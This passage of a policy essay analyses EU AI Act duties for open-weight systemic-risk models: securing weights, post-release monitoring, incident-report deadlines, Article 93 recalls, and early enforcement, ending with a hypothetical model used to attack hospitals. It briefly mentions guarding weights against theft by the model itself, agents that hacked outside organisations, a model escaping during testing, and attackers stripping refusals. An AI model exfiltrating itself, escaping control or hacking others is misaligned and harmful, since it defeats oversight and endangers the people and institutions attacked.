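The cybersecurity duty also applies fully before release. A provider following the Code keeps a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypts the copies and guards against theft by outsiders, employees and the model itself. The duty ends once the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The duty also doesn't cover a closed model that is weaker than some published one, for much the same reason that the American rule exempted such models from export controls. Article 55 doesn't mention either exception, but there would be no point in guarding a file that anyone can download.

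### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, the provider must watch for signs that its risk assessment was wrong. Some methods suggested in the Code, such as analysing records of requests and answers, work only for copies the provider runs. Others, including bug bounties, user feedback and searches of public forums and known malware, work for any model. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code's drafters recognised how hard it is to monitor open models, and that they put more weight on safeguards and documentation before release.

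Under the Code, this monitoring lasts until the provider stops making the model available. For a hosted model, that is also when people stop using it. On a literal reading, a provider of open weights could delete its download page after a year and stop monitoring while thousands of copies were still running. The Commission should close this gap, for instance by asking providers to keep monitoring for as long as the model is in substantial use.

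Providers of the most capable models must also update their Model Report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and practical possibilities for action haven't changed. An open-weight provider shouldn't rely on this exception just because its weights file is the same, since new software around the model can let it do things it couldn't do at launch. The Code separately requires an update when such a change undermines the original risk assessment.

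Providers face a stricter timetable after a serious incident. It starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, or reasonably suspects that the model contributed, even indirectly.

| Harm the model contributed to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
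| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

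These deadlines can work even if the provider doesn't control the model, but only if it hears about the harm. A host can search its own records for the attacker's requests, while an open-weight provider has to learn of the attack from the victim, the police or a newspaper, and may never learn of it. It can therefore comply fully with the Code and file no reports for years.

In its final report, the provider must also analyse the cause, including what the attacker typed and how they got past the safeguards. If the attacker ran the model on their own computer, the provider usually can't know this. The Code requires the information only to the best of the provider's knowledge, so the provider may submit an incomplete report, but the AI Office will learn less from it.

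Providers have little other official guidance on incident reports. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring, and expressly excludes reports about systemic-risk models.

### What a recall could mean

*Article 93* gives the European Commission its strongest power over a model that is already public. The Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk that an official evaluation has revealed, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

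The Commission can fine a provider that refuses such a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer to take measures. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the matter.

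Article 3 of the Act, as printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, defines the recall and withdrawal of an AI system, but the Act doesn't define the recall of a model. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* explains that a model becomes part of a system only when somebody adds other components, such as an interface. Carey argues that this division leaves a blind spot, because the Act places the systemic risk in the model while the harm happens through systems that may face little oversight.

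The system definitions are still the obvious starting point:

- Withdrawal is any measure aiming to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market.
- Recall is any measure aiming to achieve a system's return to the provider, or to take it out of service or disable it, after deployers have received it.

A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

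Withdrawal can be applied reasonably well to open weights. The provider can delete its download page, stop offering the model as a hosted service, and ask Hugging Face and other sites to remove copies. But Article 93 covers only providers, so the Commission can't use it to order a site that merely stores the file to delete it.

Recall is harder, because the provider cannot get the copies back or disable them. It can only ask businesses to take the model out of service, and some will.

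The words "aiming to" define a recall by its aim, so a provider could carry one out even though most copies survive. This seems the best reading. If a recall required getting rid of every copy, the Commission would be demanding the impossible, and any fine for failure would in effect punish the provider for having published the model. If the Commission wants to punish publication, it should show that the provider's assessment before release was inadequate.

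A provider could support its claim to have made a serious effort with evidence such as:

- the dates on which it removed its own files and switched off its hosted version
- fingerprints of the files it asked other sites to remove, with the sites' replies
- a list of the cloud companies and business users it contacted, and how many confirmed that they had stopped
- searches for modified versions, repeated over several months
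- a safer replacement, with figures on how many users switched

This evidence cannot provide a correction rate like those in product recalls, because nobody knows how many copies exist. It could show that a provider reached 90% of the businesses it knew about, but not that it reached 90% of the people who have the file.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models for testing and require corrective measures, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models on the market before 2 August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B and many other older open-weight models, have until August 2027 to comply.

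A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect a few days earlier, on 27 July. It postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028 and clarified the AI Office's powers, but it didn't postpone the duties for systemic-risk models or remove the recall power.

The Commission also drafted procedural rules that, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, would let officials inspect source code, weights and the computers that host a model. Officials can already download an open model's weights, but they would still need the provider's cooperation to see the training data, the internal test results or an unpublished version without safeguards.

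The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who drafted the safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that these included how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how companies monitor use after release. She didn't name the recipients.

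The question about theft is easy to answer when the weights are already public, but the one about monitoring is difficult for any open-weight provider. Some of these providers may well have had to answer it. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which had caused a series of security incidents that summer. The following month, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the AI Office had found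 the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, before release.

Both companies still held the weights of the models involved. By early December the Commission had not publicly used Article 93 against any open-weight model, so it had not needed to explain what recalling one would involve.

### A model that helps attack hospitals

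Suppose a European company publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model on 1 March 2027 and also sells access to a hosted version. On 1 June a security firm shows the company that the model is much better than expected at breaking into hospital networks.

If the company has found this only in tests, there has been no serious incident, so the deadlines for reporting one do not apply. But the finding undermines its reason for thinking the risk acceptable. Under the Code, the company must repeat its full risk assessment and update its Model Report within a reasonable time. It must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

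Now suppose criminals have already used a modified copy to shut down two hospitals, and a patient died after an ambulance had to go elsewhere. The company should report the breach by 6 June and the death by 11 June. If the disruption was irreversible, the deadline is 3 June. The disruption may not count as irreversible if the hospitals recover from backups after a week, but the company won't know on 3 June whether they will, so it should file by then anyway.

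The attack falls under the Code even with the model's refusals removed, because the Code covers indirect involvement and calls for an account of how attackers got around the safeguards. The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the victims and the chain of events as far as the company knows them, along with the model's role, the company's response and its recommendations to the authorities. The hospitals and the police will have to supply much of what the company doesn't know.

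The Code also requires a provider in this position to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risk before proceeding. The company can comply for its hosted version by blocking hacking requests. It can also stop distributing the public weights, but copies already downloaded will be just as dangerous when it reassesses the risk.

| Action | Who can take it |
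|---|---|
| Block attacks through the hosted version | The company |
| Remove the official download | The company |
| Remove copies and modified versions from other sites | The sites |
| Replace the model in legitimate products | The businesses that use it |
| Cut off rented computers used in the attacks | Cloud companies |
| Fix the flaws in hospital software | The software's makers |
| Install the fixes | The hospitals |
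| Delete the criminals' copies | The criminals, or police who seize their machines |

The company can therefore take only two of these steps by itself. Its reporting can still end while copies remain, because the Code counts an incident as resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the systemic risk. If the Code required the risk to disappear, the company would owe the AI Office 13 updates a year indefinitely.

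If the Commission invokes Article 93, the structured dialogue would probably achieve more than a request for recall alone. The company could promise to keep monitoring for two years, contact every business user it knows, report monthly on removals, and withhold the weights of its next model until outside testers have examined that model's hacking ability. The Commission could make these promises binding. Businesses that build products on the model could also complain if they think the company broke its duties, through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

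The company may contribute most by using the model to find the flaws that criminals are likely to find in common hospital software, and reporting them privately to the software's makers. No recall would include this work, and the company is well placed to do it because it knows the model better than anyone and has the computers to run it at scale. The makers have their own deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act once someone is exploiting a flaw. Hospitals would then need to install the fixes faster than they did before WannaCry, when 59 days were not enough time to do so.
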